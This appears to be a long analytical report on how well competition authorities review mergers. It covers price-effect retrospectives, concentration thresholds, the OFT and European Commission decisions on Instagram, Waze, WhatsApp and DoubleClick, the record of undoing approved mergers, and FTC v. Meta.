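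The draft's figures here are all relative to its higher estimate of the current threshold. The agencies had challenged only ten mergers. They proposed remedies in six, and the companies withdrew the other four, so those four are not among the draft's 130 completed mergers. Prices rose after about three-fifths of the mergers the agencies allowed. With a threshold of 5%, the agencies would challenge almost three times as many mergers, and the share of approved mergers that raised prices would fall to about half. The average price effect of approved mergers would fall by about one percentage point, to 0.2%.

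With a threshold of zero, the agencies would challenge almost two-thirds of proposed mergers. About a quarter of the mergers they approved would still be misses, and 15% of those they stopped would be false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, false alarms are only beginning to matter, because a merger that lowers prices is at least five points below the threshold.

The three-fifths figure counts any approved merger after which prices rose, even by half a percent, so it doesn't measure how often the agencies erred. An agency with a 5% threshold deliberately allows smaller increases because every challenge takes time and money and may fail in court. The share is probably lower in the published version, because the average price effect there is smaller.

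The prediction about false alarms is uncertain because it depends on the accuracy of the agencies' evidence, which the researchers had to infer from ten challenged mergers in only six deals. The draft estimates the error in that evidence at 4.3 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true figure could be far higher. When the researchers used the merging firms' own prices instead of market-wide prices, one version of the model gave an error of 18 points, with an even larger margin of uncertainty. If that were right, about a quarter of the mergers exactly at a 5% threshold would lower prices, compared with about 8% under the main estimate. The researchers also repeated the exercise using other measures of the price changes, and false alarms stayed uncommon in nearly all of them.

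The model also assumes that companies would propose the same mergers whatever the agencies did. The extra caseload is therefore an upper limit, since a stricter agency would deter companies from proposing some harmful deals. Under the same assumption, doubling the threshold would raise the average price effect of approved mergers only to about 2%, which makes merger review look almost unnecessary.

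Evidence from the drug industry suggests that companies respond to scrutiny. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, July 2023 draft) examined American acquisitions of branded, patented drugs from 2007 to 2019. It found that deals too small to require notifying the antitrust authorities raised the drugs' net prices by 60% on average, while the larger, notified deals had a small effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Feng and colleagues think scrutiny screens out the harmful deals.

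Small and large drug deals may differ in other ways, and companies may keep a harmful deal small to avoid notifying it. In either case, the modest average effect of notified mergers partly results from the review. If Congress repealed the duty to notify, price increases would probably be larger than the record of approved mergers suggests.

### Whether concentration predicts harm

Agencies usually start with market concentration when deciding which mergers deserve a full investigation. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. If five firms have shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225, or 2,150. If the 30% firm merges with one of the 20% firms, their combined share of 50% contributes 2,500, and the index rises to 3,350. The increase of 1,200 is twice the product of the merging firms'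 shares (2 × 30 × 20).

American merger guidelines use the index to set a structural presumption, which treats a merger as harmful, unless shown otherwise, when concentration passes set thresholds. During the years covered by the consumer-goods study, the presumption came to apply to mergers that raised the index by more than 200 points to a level above 2,500. In July 2023 the agencies proposed returning to the stricter 1982 thresholds, an increase of 100 points and a level of 1,800.

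The increase in the index helps predict price rises. In the published study, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that larger increases in concentration and larger combined market shares were associated with larger price rises. In the December 2023 draft, each additional 100-point increase in the index was associated with an additional rise of about 0.3 percentage points in the merging firms' prices. The link between the increase in concentration and market-wide prices became stronger after the researchers accounted for agencies having stopped the worst mergers. In their model of the agency, the initial expected price rise was about 6% for a merger that met the presumption and 0.7% for one that raised no concern.

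The results for the level of the index, as opposed to the increase, were contradictory. Across mergers, those in more concentrated markets had smaller price rises, probably because agencies approve such mergers only if they have good grounds to expect cost savings. Among cities affected by the same merger, however, prices rose more in the more concentrated ones. The merging firms' prices rose 2.9 points more in cities that met the presumption than in the least concentrated cities. They also rose 2.3 points more in cities where the index was above 2,500 but the merger increased it by less than 100, which the guidelines treated as safe.

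Merger simulations use more information than the index does. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and actual price changes for 101 consumer-goods mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, but they identified the mergers with large price changes better than structural presumptions did. Part of the overprediction may come from the sample, which contains only completed mergers. Agencies would have been more willing to allow a merger with a forecast of large price rises if they had other reasons to doubt the forecast.

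For hospitals, how patients choose matters more than any general measure of concentration. Vita and Osinski recount that an appeals court cited several of the FTC's hospital retrospectives in 2016 when it ruled for the agency in a hospital merger case. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023) studied the price effects of American hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016 and, according to Bhattacharya and colleagues, found that measures of substitution between the merging hospitals helped predict those effects. Two hospitals may each have a small share of a large region but be the only two that people in one town consider, so a merger would leave those patients and their insurers with little choice.

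### The European record

Mariuzzo and colleagues collected 27 estimates of price changes for European mergers that went ahead, and the average was a rise of 3.0%. Most of that average comes from one case, in which GSK and AstraZeneca combined their painkiller businesses in Sweden. Difference-in-differences gave a price rise of 42% there, and a simulation gave 34%. Without those two estimates, the average is 0.2%. About three-quarters of all the estimated changes were smaller than 5%.

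Unlike Kwoka, they found that prices did not rise on average after mergers approved with remedies. They warn against comparing the two collections, since the American one may contain more mergers in highly concentrated markets. Price rises were also more likely in concentrated European markets, although remedies reduced them. They found that few of the decisions were genuine errors, but their sample is small and, like Kwoka's, depends on which mergers researchers chose to study.

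Alfano and colleagues have the larger European sample, 152 mergers that the European Commission approved. By their revenue test, the average merger left customers neither better nor worse off, but around 20% of mergers significantly harmed them. The Commission clears most deals after a short investigation and investigates doubtful ones in depth. Of the 15 mergers in the main sample approved after an in-depth investigation, six harmed customers, though 15 cases are too few to give a reliable rate. The Commission had evidently identified these six deals as risky, but its scrutiny and any remedies did not prevent the harm.

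Alfano and colleagues also calculated how much a merger must cut costs to leave customers no worse off. In their model, the price that a firm charges depends on its share of customers' spending, s, and on σ, which measures how readily customers switch between products:

price ÷ cost = (σ + s / (1 − s)) / (σ − 1)

Suppose that σ is 4 and that two firms, each with a 20% share, merge. Before the merger, each firm charged (4 + 0.25) / 3, or 1.42 times its cost. With a combined share of 40%, the merged firm charges (4 + 0.67) / 3, or 1.56 times its cost. To keep its price unchanged, it must cut its costs by about 9%.

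For the mergers in their sample, the necessary saving was roughly 6–11% if the Commission cleared the deal after the first investigation, and 14–24% if it went on to the second, in-depth one. The neutral average is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the merging firms usually achieved large savings or improved their products considerably. Anyone who doubts that most companies manage this has reason to doubt the revenue test too. To check whether the savings came from job cuts, Alfano and colleagues looked at employment and found that most mergers had no detectable effect on it. A minority reduced it, especially among deals that had gone through the in-depth investigation.

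### Predicted disasters that did not happen

People who think merger control is strict enough, or too strict, can point to approvals that critics expected to go badly. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organization that generally opposes tougher antitrust enforcement, examines several in a white paper, including Google's purchase of the fitness tracker maker Fitbit. Critics called that approval a terrible decision. According to ICLE, Google has not used Fitbit's data in its advertising platform, even in the United States, where it is free to do so, and the purchase helped it enter the smartwatch market and compete with Apple.

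This is fair evidence against the specific prediction about advertising data. It is weaker evidence that the merger did no harm, because nobody knows what Fitbit would have sold, or at what price, as an independent company. ICLE also chose its own cases, and a list of feared mergers that turned out well is as selective as a collection of mergers that researchers studied because they looked suspicious. Neither shows how often approved mergers cause harm. The consumer-goods and European studies are better suited to that question, and both found a small or neutral average effect but a substantial minority of harmful deals.

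ICLE also discusses Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram, now one of the best-known mergers that regulators may have been wrong to allow. According to its white paper, almost nobody raised antitrust objections at the time, and many commentators thought Facebook had made a poor business decision. If that is right, a stricter threshold alone would not have stopped the deal, because the agency would still have needed a reason to expect harm.

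## Why forecasts failed in digital mergers

Almost nobody objected in public when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012, but during the official review some of Facebook's rivals and advertisers described Instagram as more than a photo app. Britain's competition authority at the time, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), approved the deal anyway. Its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later commissioned the consultancy Lear to review that approval and several others involving digital companies.

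*Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019) assessed whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence that the OFT had or could have obtained, and then examined what happened in the market. It also looked for theories of harm (accounts of how a merger would damage competition) that the OFT had left out.

The retrospective reviews of these mergers could not use difference-in-differences to measure the effects. The main worry was what a small company might become, and its position before the merger was a poor guide to how it would have developed on its own. The apps were also available worldwide, so there was no unaffected country to use for comparison. The reviews' findings about outcomes therefore rest on market data and interviews, and are much less firm than a measured price change.

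### Facebook and Instagram

In 2012 Instagram was a free app for taking, editing and sharing photos, with no advertising. Facebook had just launched a similar app, Facebook Camera. The OFT first asked whether the merger would weaken competition between photo apps. People had downloaded Instagram more than 45 times as often as Facebook Camera, and several other photo apps were well ahead of Facebook's, so the OFT concluded that Instagram had closer competitors than Facebook. It added that photo apps were worth little to advertisers because people spent little time on them.

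The OFT then considered whether Instagram could grow into a rival social network. Companies it consulted agreed that Instagram could add features like Facebook's without much trouble or expense. The OFT still saw no sign that Instagram was particularly well placed to challenge Facebook in the short run, and it named Google, Yahoo and Microsoft as Facebook's main competitors for brand advertising. It also did not expect Facebook to stop Instagram users from posting photos to other networks, because people liked Instagram partly for that feature and could switch to another photo app.

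The OFT cleared Facebook's purchase of Instagram on August 14, 2012. The FTC closed its investigation a week later by a 5–0 vote, according to Computer Weekly's *Facebook gets green light for Instagram acquisition*. The FTC later sued over the purchase, in 2020.

Argentesi and colleagues found weaknesses in each of these arguments. Time spent is a better measure than downloads, because people try free apps that they then hardly open. In September 2012, the month after the decision, people spent 16.4 million minutes on Instagram, 12.2 million on Twitter and half a million on Photobucket, another photo app, excluding time on Wi-Fi. The OFT had good reason to ask for such data, because the companies it consulted disagreed. One Facebook advertiser thought Instagram offered no marketing opportunities, but another compared it with Facebook before Facebook sold advertising.

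The OFT also misjudged what Facebook would gain by cutting off other networks. Instagram had no revenue, so Facebook lost no income when a user left Instagram, but it earned advertising money when a user spent more time on Facebook. At the end of 2012, Instagram photos stopped appearing in Twitter feeds, and Twitter users saw only a link to Instagram. The OFT had foreseen this kind of move and predicted that it would be unprofitable. Facebook evidently thought otherwise, although by then Instagram was becoming a competitor of Twitter.

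The OFT's most serious omission was that it never analyzed advertisers' choices. Suppose a shoe company wants to reach a woman who uses both Facebook and Instagram. Before the merger, it can buy her attention from either company. Afterward, only one company sells it, unless she also uses a third network. Overlap between the merging firms' users is therefore a concern for advertisers, although authorities had usually found it reassuring when people used several services, since such people can easily drop one. The share of British Facebook users who also visited Instagram rose from 29% in 2015 to almost 60% in 2018.

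In Britain, Instagram grew from 14 million users in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018. Facebook's share of time spent on social networks fell from 86% to 58% over roughly the same period, yet its British advertising revenue doubled and its revenue per hour of use about quadrupled. Advertisers may have paid more because Facebook had become better at targeting, because they had fewer alternatives, or both.

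Nobody knows whether users and advertisers would have been better off if the OFT had stopped the deal. Facebook gave Instagram servers, spam filters, translation and an advertising sales team, and Instagram might have stalled without them, though much of this account comes from interviews with Facebook's representatives. Snapchat provides more independent evidence, but it is mixed. Snapchat's share of users' time reached 18% in 2018 without Facebook's help, which suggests that Instagram could have grown alone. But Snapchat earned only £66 million from British advertising that year, while Instagram earned £649 million with 11% of users' time, which suggests that Facebook's help was valuable. Snapchat was also competing with a Facebook that already owned Instagram, so the merger may have held down Snapchat's earnings.

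Lear's reviewers did not choose between these possibilities. In a later paper, *Merger Policy in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) went a little further. They thought the authorities might have done better to risk intervening unnecessarily, because an independent Instagram was a rare chance to challenge Facebook, and strengthening Facebook's position could do more harm than losing the merger's benefits.

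### Google and Waze

Waze is a navigation app whose users build the map and report traffic as they drive. Google bought it in June 2013 for $966 million, and the UK's Office of Fair Trading (OFT) opened an investigation in September, after the deal had closed. The companies argued that the OFT had no power to intervene because offering free apps was not an economic activity. The OFT rejected this in *Completed acquisition by Motorola Mobility Holding (Google, Inc.) of Waze Mobile Limited* (2013), pointing out that app makers often build an audience first and sell advertising later.

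The OFT was concerned that Google would have less reason to improve its maps once it owned an innovative rival. Waze had grown quickly in Britain and was among the most popular navigation apps after Google's. Several competitors warned that nobody else could easily repeat what Waze had done. Waze was also seeking a deal to pre-install its app on phones. But its British map was not yet as good as Google's, its future growth was uncertain, and the OFT could not be sure that the deal would happen or bring in many users. It concluded that the evidence was not "determinative" of Waze becoming a significant competitor.

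That was a high bar for the OFT, which was deciding whether to refer the merger to the Competition Commission for an in-depth investigation, not whether to ban it. The law required a referral if the merger "may be expected" to reduce competition substantially. Argentesi and colleagues thought there may have been enough evidence to conclude that Waze could become a serious competitor, though they doubted whether the evidence would have justified a ban.

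They also found that the OFT had asked the wrong question about network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. More Waze drivers meant better maps and traffic reports, which attracted more drivers. The OFT asked whether Waze was already large enough in Britain to benefit from "significant and insuperable" network effects, and decided it was not. It should have asked whether the effects could speed up Waze's growth from its existing size.

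The OFT's other main argument was that Apple Maps would constrain Google. But Apple Maps ran only on Apple devices, which made up about 30% of British smartphone sales, while Android phones made up 55%. If Google had filled its Android maps with advertisements, Android users could not have switched to Apple Maps without buying another phone. The OFT argued in a footnote that Google and Apple competed to sell phones, so an improvement on one system would spread to the other. Argentesi and colleagues found no evidence that people chose phones for their navigation apps. In 2012, Apple had recommended Waze to its customers while it repaired its own faulty maps.

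The OFT knew that apps like Waze earn their money later, but it did not examine how Google earned money from maps. Location data helps companies target advertising and decide where to open shops, and buying Waze gave Google more of that data.

In January 2015, Google Maps had 95% of Android users of navigation apps in Britain and Waze had 4%, although these figures overstate Google's share because they include people who used its maps for other purposes. Android users had little choice outside Google, but the figures don't show how Waze would have fared without the merger. It might have grown, found another buyer or shut down. Other large companies had approached Waze without buying it, but mostly around the time of Google's bid, which may have deterred them. The merger also helped Google improve its maps, which many people use. Lear's reviewers could not say whether the approval had harmed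 consumers.

### Facebook and WhatsApp

When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, it asked whether Facebook could combine the two services' users into a single, much larger network. According to Mondaq's *Commission Fines Facebook 110 Million for Providing Misleading Information in WhatsApp Review*, other companies said this would be relatively easy. Facebook said in both its notification and its reply to a written question that it would be technically difficult, because Facebook identified people by an account number and WhatsApp by a phone number.

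The Commission accepted Facebook's claim and stated in its decision that Facebook could not match the two identifiers automatically and reliably, according to Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts*. On October 3, ten days after Facebook's second assurance, the Commission cleared the deal without conditions or an in-depth investigation.

In June 2016 Facebook told the European Commission about planned improvements that relied on a form of matching "not widely available in 2014". That August WhatsApp changed its terms to allow account linking. The Commission found that Facebook had known in 2014 that matching was possible and had been "at least negligent", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook 110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017). In May 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million, less than 1% of what the company had paid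 for WhatsApp. Facebook admitted fault and did not plan to appeal.

The Commission let the approval stand. It maintained that it had also made an "even if" assessment, which assumed that Facebook could match the accounts, and would have cleared the deal on that basis too, Computing's *Facebook fined €110m for claiming it would not 'user match'* reports. The European consumer organization BEUC regretted that the Commission had not reconsidered, according to Agence Europe's *Facebook fined EUR110 million for providing incorrect information when it acquired WhatsApp*.

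The Commission's defense is plausible, but the Commission was judging its own decision, and an authority that believes a scenario is impossible has little reason to examine it closely. Still, the fine establishes only that the Commission had relied on false information, not that correct information would have changed its decision or that the merger did harm.

WhatsApp carried no advertisements, so the Commission also asked whether Facebook might introduce them or use WhatsApp's data to target advertisements elsewhere. It concluded that advertisements could drive users away and that enough other companies would still sell advertising space. It also found that much valuable user data lay outside Facebook's "exclusive control", according to AFP's report, *EU clears Facebook's $19 bn buyout of WhatsApp* (2014).

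Argentesi and colleagues objected that the Commission had compared Facebook with nearly every seller of online advertising space, a market so broad that virtually no merger in it would look worrying. In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Facebook was combining data from its own site, WhatsApp and Instagram into detailed profiles, and barred it from doing so without users' consent.

### Google and DoubleClick

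DoubleClick made software that places the right advertisement on a web page when someone opens it. When Google, the leading seller of search advertising, bid for the company, the European Commission asked whether the two would have become competitors without the merger. DoubleClick was planning an exchange to connect advertisers with websites, which Google already did, and Google was developing software like DoubleClick's.

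According to Argentesi and colleagues, the Commission looked for advantages that only DoubleClick would have had. Other companies were also combining advertising software with sales. DoubleClick's customers preferred to use several suppliers, and their contracts restricted what it could do with the data it collected. The Commission accepted that DoubleClick might become an effective competitor to Google but expected enough other competitors to remain, including Microsoft and Yahoo. It cleared the merger in March 2008.

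Twelve years later the CMA studied digital advertising and found that Google had bought companies throughout the supply chain, most notably DoubleClick. It concluded that Google had since been able to favor its own services and reinforce its market power. This casts doubt on the Commission's forecast that the remaining competitors would be enough. But the CMA was describing the market as it then stood, and did not estimate how it would have developed if DoubleClick had stayed independent.

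### Four kinds of failure

The errors in these cases had different causes and would need different corrections.

| Kind of failure | Where it occurred | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The authority did not ask an important question | The OFT did not analyze advertisers' choices (Instagram) or income from maps (Waze) | Working out how the company earns money, or could |
| The authority dismissed a signal as speculative | Instagram's and Waze's potential to become strong rivals | A standard of proof that allows action on a moderate chance of a large loss |
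| The authority relied on the firm's own account | Account matching at WhatsApp | Technical staff who can test the claim |
| The market changed in a way that nobody forecast | Instagram's rise as an advertising business, and Google's position after it bought DoubleClick | Checking again after approval |

Regulators can only ask the right questions if they know which ones matter. Economists developed much of the argument about overlapping users after 2012. Argentesi and colleagues accept that the gaps they found are easier to see today, but say the gaps do not undermine the legitimacy of the decisions. Even so, the OFT did not need new theory to ask how much time people spent on Instagram.

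The OFT's treatment of Waze depended more on the standard of proof than on a lack of evidence. Suppose a small app has a one-in-five chance of becoming a strong rival, which would be worth £500 million to users, and the merger would certainly save them £40 million. The expected loss from approving the merger is £100 million, more than twice the saving. But an authority that must show harm is more likely than not has to clear the deal, because the chance of harm is only one in five.

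The WhatsApp case differs because Facebook had the correct information, and other companies had contradicted Facebook before the decision. A fine may deter the next firm from misleading an authority, but it does not reverse the approval already granted.

The last kind of failure is closest to what Collingridge meant by ignorance. In 2012 the OFT could have examined Instagram's prospects more closely, but it could hardly have foreseen that people would spend much less time on Facebook while its advertising revenue doubled. Nor did it list Snapchat, founded only the year before, among Facebook's main competitors. Better analysis at the time of the decision cannot prevent errors like these, which an authority can only notice afterwards.

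### Why young companies are hard to assess

Amazon, Facebook and Google bought 299 companies between 2008 and 2018, and nearly 60% of them were four years old or younger, according to Argentesi and colleagues. The median age was 6.5 years for Amazon's purchases, 4 for Google's and 2.5 for Facebook's. Instagram, launched in October 2010, was less than two years old when Facebook bought it.

An authority can measure very little about a company of that age. Its product is often free, so there is no price to study, and it has hardly any revenue because its owners are still looking for users. Its market share is small or is in a market it will soon leave, as Instagram did. Two years of data are too few to project a trend, and the founders may soon drop their business plan. An economist who reviews the merger later has the same difficulty, because the company's early history gives no firm basis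 for estimating what it would have done had it stayed independent.

Competition authorities did not review most of these purchases. Many countries require companies to notify a merger only when their turnover passes a threshold, which start-ups without revenue rarely reach. Blocking all such purchases would not be sensible, because most involved products that complemented the buyer's own, and some gave the buyer skills or technology that improved its services.

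Argentesi and colleagues suggest using the purchase price to pick out deals that deserve a closer look. A buyer will pay no more than the company is worth alone plus the extra profit it expects from the merger. If a start-up would be worth £50 million alone and sells for £900 million, the buyer expects at least £850 million of extra profit. The authority cannot tell from the price whether that profit would come from a better product or from the removal of a rival. It also has to estimate what the start-up is worth alone, which raises the original difficulty again.

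### What authorities changed

Lear's reviewers recommended that authorities look further ahead than the usual two years, study how advertising markets work, and accept more uncertainty about what a company would have done without the merger. They acknowledged that an authority that acts on more speculative forecasts will block some harmless mergers, make its decisions harder to predict, and lose more cases in court.

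The CMA adopted much of this advice in new merger guidelines in 2021. As it explained in a note for the OECD's *Theories of Harm for Digital Mergers* (2023), it can now find that a merger would harm competition despite uncertainty or a lack of historical data. It can give more weight to internal documents and expansion plans, and look more than two years ahead. It can also object to the loss of a potential competitor, even if that competitor is unlikely to enter, when the threat of entry pushes established firms to innovate. The guidelines have a new section on platforms that serve both users and advertisers. Since 2018 the CMA has had a unit of data specialists who can audit a company's data flows and algorithms, so it need not rely entirely on the company's description of them.

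The effect was clear in the case of Giphy, a library of GIFs that Facebook had bought. Giphy had begun testing a new kind of advertising, much as some people had expected Instagram to do. In November 2021 the CMA found that Giphy could have become a competitor in display advertising and ordered Meta (formerly Facebook) to sell it. An appeal tribunal upheld the CMA's reasoning on every point of substance but sent the case back over the handling of confidential information. The CMA reached the same result in 2022.

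In 2020 the CMA blocked the travel-technology company Sabre from buying Farelogix, predicting that without the merger Sabre would develop a competing product itself. Within months Sabre announced what its chief executive called "essentially a Farelogix replacement". This rare evidence of what happened after a blocked merger supports the CMA's forecast about Sabre's plans, but it doesn't show that blocking the merger left airlines and passengers better off.

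The CMA still intervenes in few mergers under its new approach. It considers around 750 deals a year, investigates 12 to 14 in depth and prohibits only a few. A law that Parliament passed in 2024 requires the largest platforms to report certain purchases before completing them, which brings more deals to the CMA's attention. The law also lets the CMA impose conduct rules on platforms with entrenched market power, for example by making them share data or keep datasets separate. The CMA can use these powers even if nobody foresaw the problem when the platform bought its rivals.

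## What happens when regulators try to undo an approval

An American agency can challenge a merger that it has already cleared. Patel (2020) explains in *Merger Breakups* that no time limit applies when the government seeks a break-up rather than damages. When the FTC closes an investigation, it sometimes tells the companies in writing that it may act again. In practice, agencies seldom use this power, and when they do, the results are often poor.

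### Forty-eight attempts

*Confronting Consummated Mergers* (Kwoka and Valletti, 2025) covers all 48 enforcement actions that US agencies brought against completed mergers from 2001 to 2023. Only two ended with a purely structural remedy, such as the sale of a business. Most ended with a mix of asset sales and rules of conduct. Agencies that had waited longer were more likely to settle for rules of conduct alone, presumably because less could still be separated. In 44% of cases, the assets the company had to sell were no longer in the market two to four years later.

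An asset can stay in the market without restoring competition. A factory might keep running under a new owner but win only 2% of sales where it once had 20%. Kwoka and Valletti could not assess how well the surviving assets competed, so 56% is the highest success rate consistent with their data, and the real rate is probably lower.

Some of the lost assets might have disappeared anyway, for example because a product went out of date. To separate those losses from failures of the remedy, an economist would need a comparison group of similar businesses that no agency had ordered sold. The sample is also small. The 44% must describe fewer than 48 cases, because those that ended with rules of conduct alone involved no sale.

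According to Kwoka and Valletti, the assets were more likely to survive when the agency acted soon after the merger, when the buyer was an independent company rather than the original owner or a start-up, and when the companies had notified the merger in advance. Speed plausibly helps because the plants, staff and customer lists may still be separate in the first months. But agencies also move fastest when the harm is obvious and the remedy is simple, and those cases would probably have gone better at any speed. Notification may not explain the better outcomes either, since notified mergers are larger and may involve sturdier businesses.

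The 48 cases also leave out every harmful merger that agencies did not pursue because they saw no workable remedy. If those mergers are harder to undo, the sample makes late correction look easier than it is.

### Mergers the agencies had already cleared

Most of the 48 cases probably did not reverse an approval. Patel searched for challenges to mergers that the agencies had already reviewed and cleared, and found only four between 2001 and January 2020. Most of the other cases involved deals that the companies did not have to report to the agencies.

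| Merger | Deal completed | Agency sued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearst and Medi-Span (drug information) | 1998 | April 2001 | Hearst sold the business and gave up $19 million in profits in December 2001 |
| Chicago Bridge & Iron and Pitt-Des Moines (industrial storage tanks) | Early 2001 | October 2001 | An appeals court upheld a break-up in 2008 |
| Deere and Precision Planting (farm equipment) | Never | August 2016 | The companies abandoned the deal |
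| Parker-Hannifin and CLARCOR (filters) | Early 2017 | September 2017 | Parker-Hannifin agreed to sell the fuel-filter business in December 2017 |

In each case the agency acted within about three years of the deal, usually after hearing from someone in the market. Hearst's customers complained of steep price rises, and the FTC then discovered that Hearst had left required documents out of its notification. A competitor apparently prompted the Deere case. The problem was also usually easy to isolate. In Parker-Hannifin's purchase of CLARCOR, the Justice Department objected only to the fuel-filter business, a small part of the deal that Parker-Hannifin could sell without disturbing the rest. Only the Chicago Bridge case required breaking up a combined company, and it took about seven years even though the FTC opened its investigation a week after the merger cleared.

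Before 1976, agencies usually sued after the merger, and cases were often long. The government challenged El Paso Natural Gas's purchase of another pipeline company, and after seven years of litigation the Supreme Court ordered the companies to separate "without delay", but the separation took ten more years. A lawyer for the acquired company told the Senate that the case had cost many millions of dollars and had left the western gas market uncompetitive for a decade after the Court's ruling.

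In 1969 the economist Kenneth Elzinga graded the remedies in 39 such cases. Ten were successful by one of his two measures, but only four were sufficient or better by the other. His grades and Kwoka and Valletti's survival rates measure different things, so comparing them cannot show whether agencies have improved.

Sometimes an agency wins and then decides that a break-up would do more harm than good. The FTC challenged Evanston Northwestern's purchase of Highland Park Hospital, near Chicago, partly because one of its own merger retrospectives had found that prices rose. An administrative judge ordered the hospitals to separate. In 2007, seven years after the merger, the FTC's commissioners agreed that it was illegal but replaced the break-up with rules of conduct, because the owner had invested in Highland Park and patients might lose the improvements. In Collingridge's terms, the merger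 had become entrenched, and reversing it could have hurt the patients whom the FTC wanted to protect as well as the owner.

### How well remedies work in general

Authorities also rely heavily on remedies before mergers close. The economists Nocke and Rhodes report that more than 60% of the mergers that US authorities challenged between 2003 and 2012 later went ahead with remedies. In its in-depth investigations from 1990 to 2024, the European Commission cleared mergers with remedies almost five times as often as it prohibited them.

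Businesses that are sold under these remedies often shrink. Dong, Koh and colleagues (2026), three of whom work at the FTC, followed American grocery stores that merging chains had to sell. Over five years the stores lost 31% of their employment on average, because many closed and the others cut staff. Sales fell by a similar amount.

Moss (2024), in *Fixing the Fix*, traces many failed remedies to buyers who could not or would not compete effectively. One of Moss's examples is the merger of the grocery chains Safeway and Albertsons. The regional chain Haggen bought most of the stores they had to sell and filed for bankruptcy within a year. A store sold by a national chain loses the chain's warehouses, own-brand products and advertising, and the new owner has to replace them while competing with the company that kept them.

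Remedies imposed at the time of a merger also fail, so delay cannot explain all of the 44% failure rate that Kwoka and Valletti found. Measuring how much of it comes from delay would require comparing early and late asset sales in similar businesses, which nobody has yet done.

Rules of conduct have a different weakness. Kwoka, in *Revisiting Structural Remedies*, argues that a rule against a profitable action gives the merged company a reason to find a way around it. He also thinks structural remedies have a more mixed record than their advocates believe and should be used much more narrowly than agencies have used them. Blocking a merger is therefore more reliable when an agency expects serious harm. Once a merger has happened, the agency may have only a weak remedy available, or none.

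### FTC v. Meta

In December 2020, the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which the agency had let through eight and six years earlier. It claimed that Facebook had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had protected it by buying rivals. The FTC defined this market as Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe.

Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's first complaint in 2021 because the agency had asserted that Meta had a monopoly without supporting the claim. He let a fuller version proceed in 2022 and held a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025. That November, he ruled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that Meta had no monopoly, so he did not need to consider whether the purchases had harmed competition.

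The FTC's case depended heavily on whether it had to prove a current monopoly or only a past one. It had sued under a provision that lets it seek an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took the present tense literally and required proof that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. When the FTC argued that a past violation could still be doing harm, he replied that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme" but was not the one Congress had passed.

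By 2025, TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, had more than 170 million American users a month. Its main feed shows videos that an algorithm picks for each user, most of them by strangers, and Meta had rebuilt its own apps to work in a similar way. Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Boasberg also considered what users did when an app became unavailable, as when India banned TikTok or Meta's apps went down in 2021. He concluded that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the same market as Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's share of that market was too small for a monopoly.

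One reading of this outcome is that delay destroyed a good case. An FTC spokesman said Meta's market power had been "on full display" in 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). Boasberg accepted that it might once have made sense to treat social networking as a separate market. If courts judge the market as it stands on the date of the ruling, a company gains from every month that a case drags on, and social media changes a lot in five years.

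However, the FTC was responsible for much of the delay, because it waited until 2020 to sue and its first complaint was inadequate. An earlier trial might not have changed the outcome. TikTok had already been in the United States for two years when the FTC sued, and Boasberg had doubted the FTC's definition of the market as early as 2021.

The other reading is that the market corrected itself. Faster and cheaper mobile data let people watch video anywhere, and a company that few would have called a rival in 2012 took a large share of their time. Boasberg found that Meta's apps had kept improving. He also noted that Meta's expected returns had risen as its business moved away from friends' posts, the part it supposedly monopolized, when that shift should have reduced any monopoly profits. If he was right, a break-up would have cost a great deal to address a problem that was already fading.

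The ruling is good evidence that Meta lacked a monopoly in 2025, but it provides very little evidence about whether the FTC should have cleared the Instagram purchase, because competition in 2025 does not show that the approvals were harmless in the years before TikTok's rise. The ruling does show that an agency can be right about an old merger and still lose because the market has changed by the time a judge decides.

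The FTC might have had an easier time against Meta under the Clayton Act. Patel describes a rule from the Supreme Court's 1957 du Pont decision that lets an agency challenging a merger under that act rely on market conditions at the time it sues. The rule allowed the government to challenge du Pont's stake in General Motors about thirty years after the purchase. The FTC instead accused Meta of monopolization under the Sherman Act, which required it to show continuing monopoly power.

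The FTC is now asking the appeals court in Washington to adopt a similar date. It argues that the question was whether Meta had a monopoly when the FTC sued, rather than when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). It told the court that no other judge had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). Meta answered in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October, and news reports up to early December 2026 mention no ruling.

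### Live Nation and approval with conditions

Unlike the FTC with Instagram, the Justice Department expected harm from Live Nation's merger with Ticketmaster in 2010 and tried to prevent that harm. It relied on two new ticketing rivals and on Live Nation's promise not to retaliate against venues. In 2019 the department concluded that Live Nation had repeatedly broken that promise, but it had the merger conditions extended instead of breaking up the company. It sued for a break-up in 2024.

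Retaliation is hard to police. If a venue changes ticket sellers and then gets fewer concerts, Live Nation may be punishing it, or the artists may have preferred another city. An official has to tell these apart for many venues, year after year, and the company knows much more about its reasons than the official.

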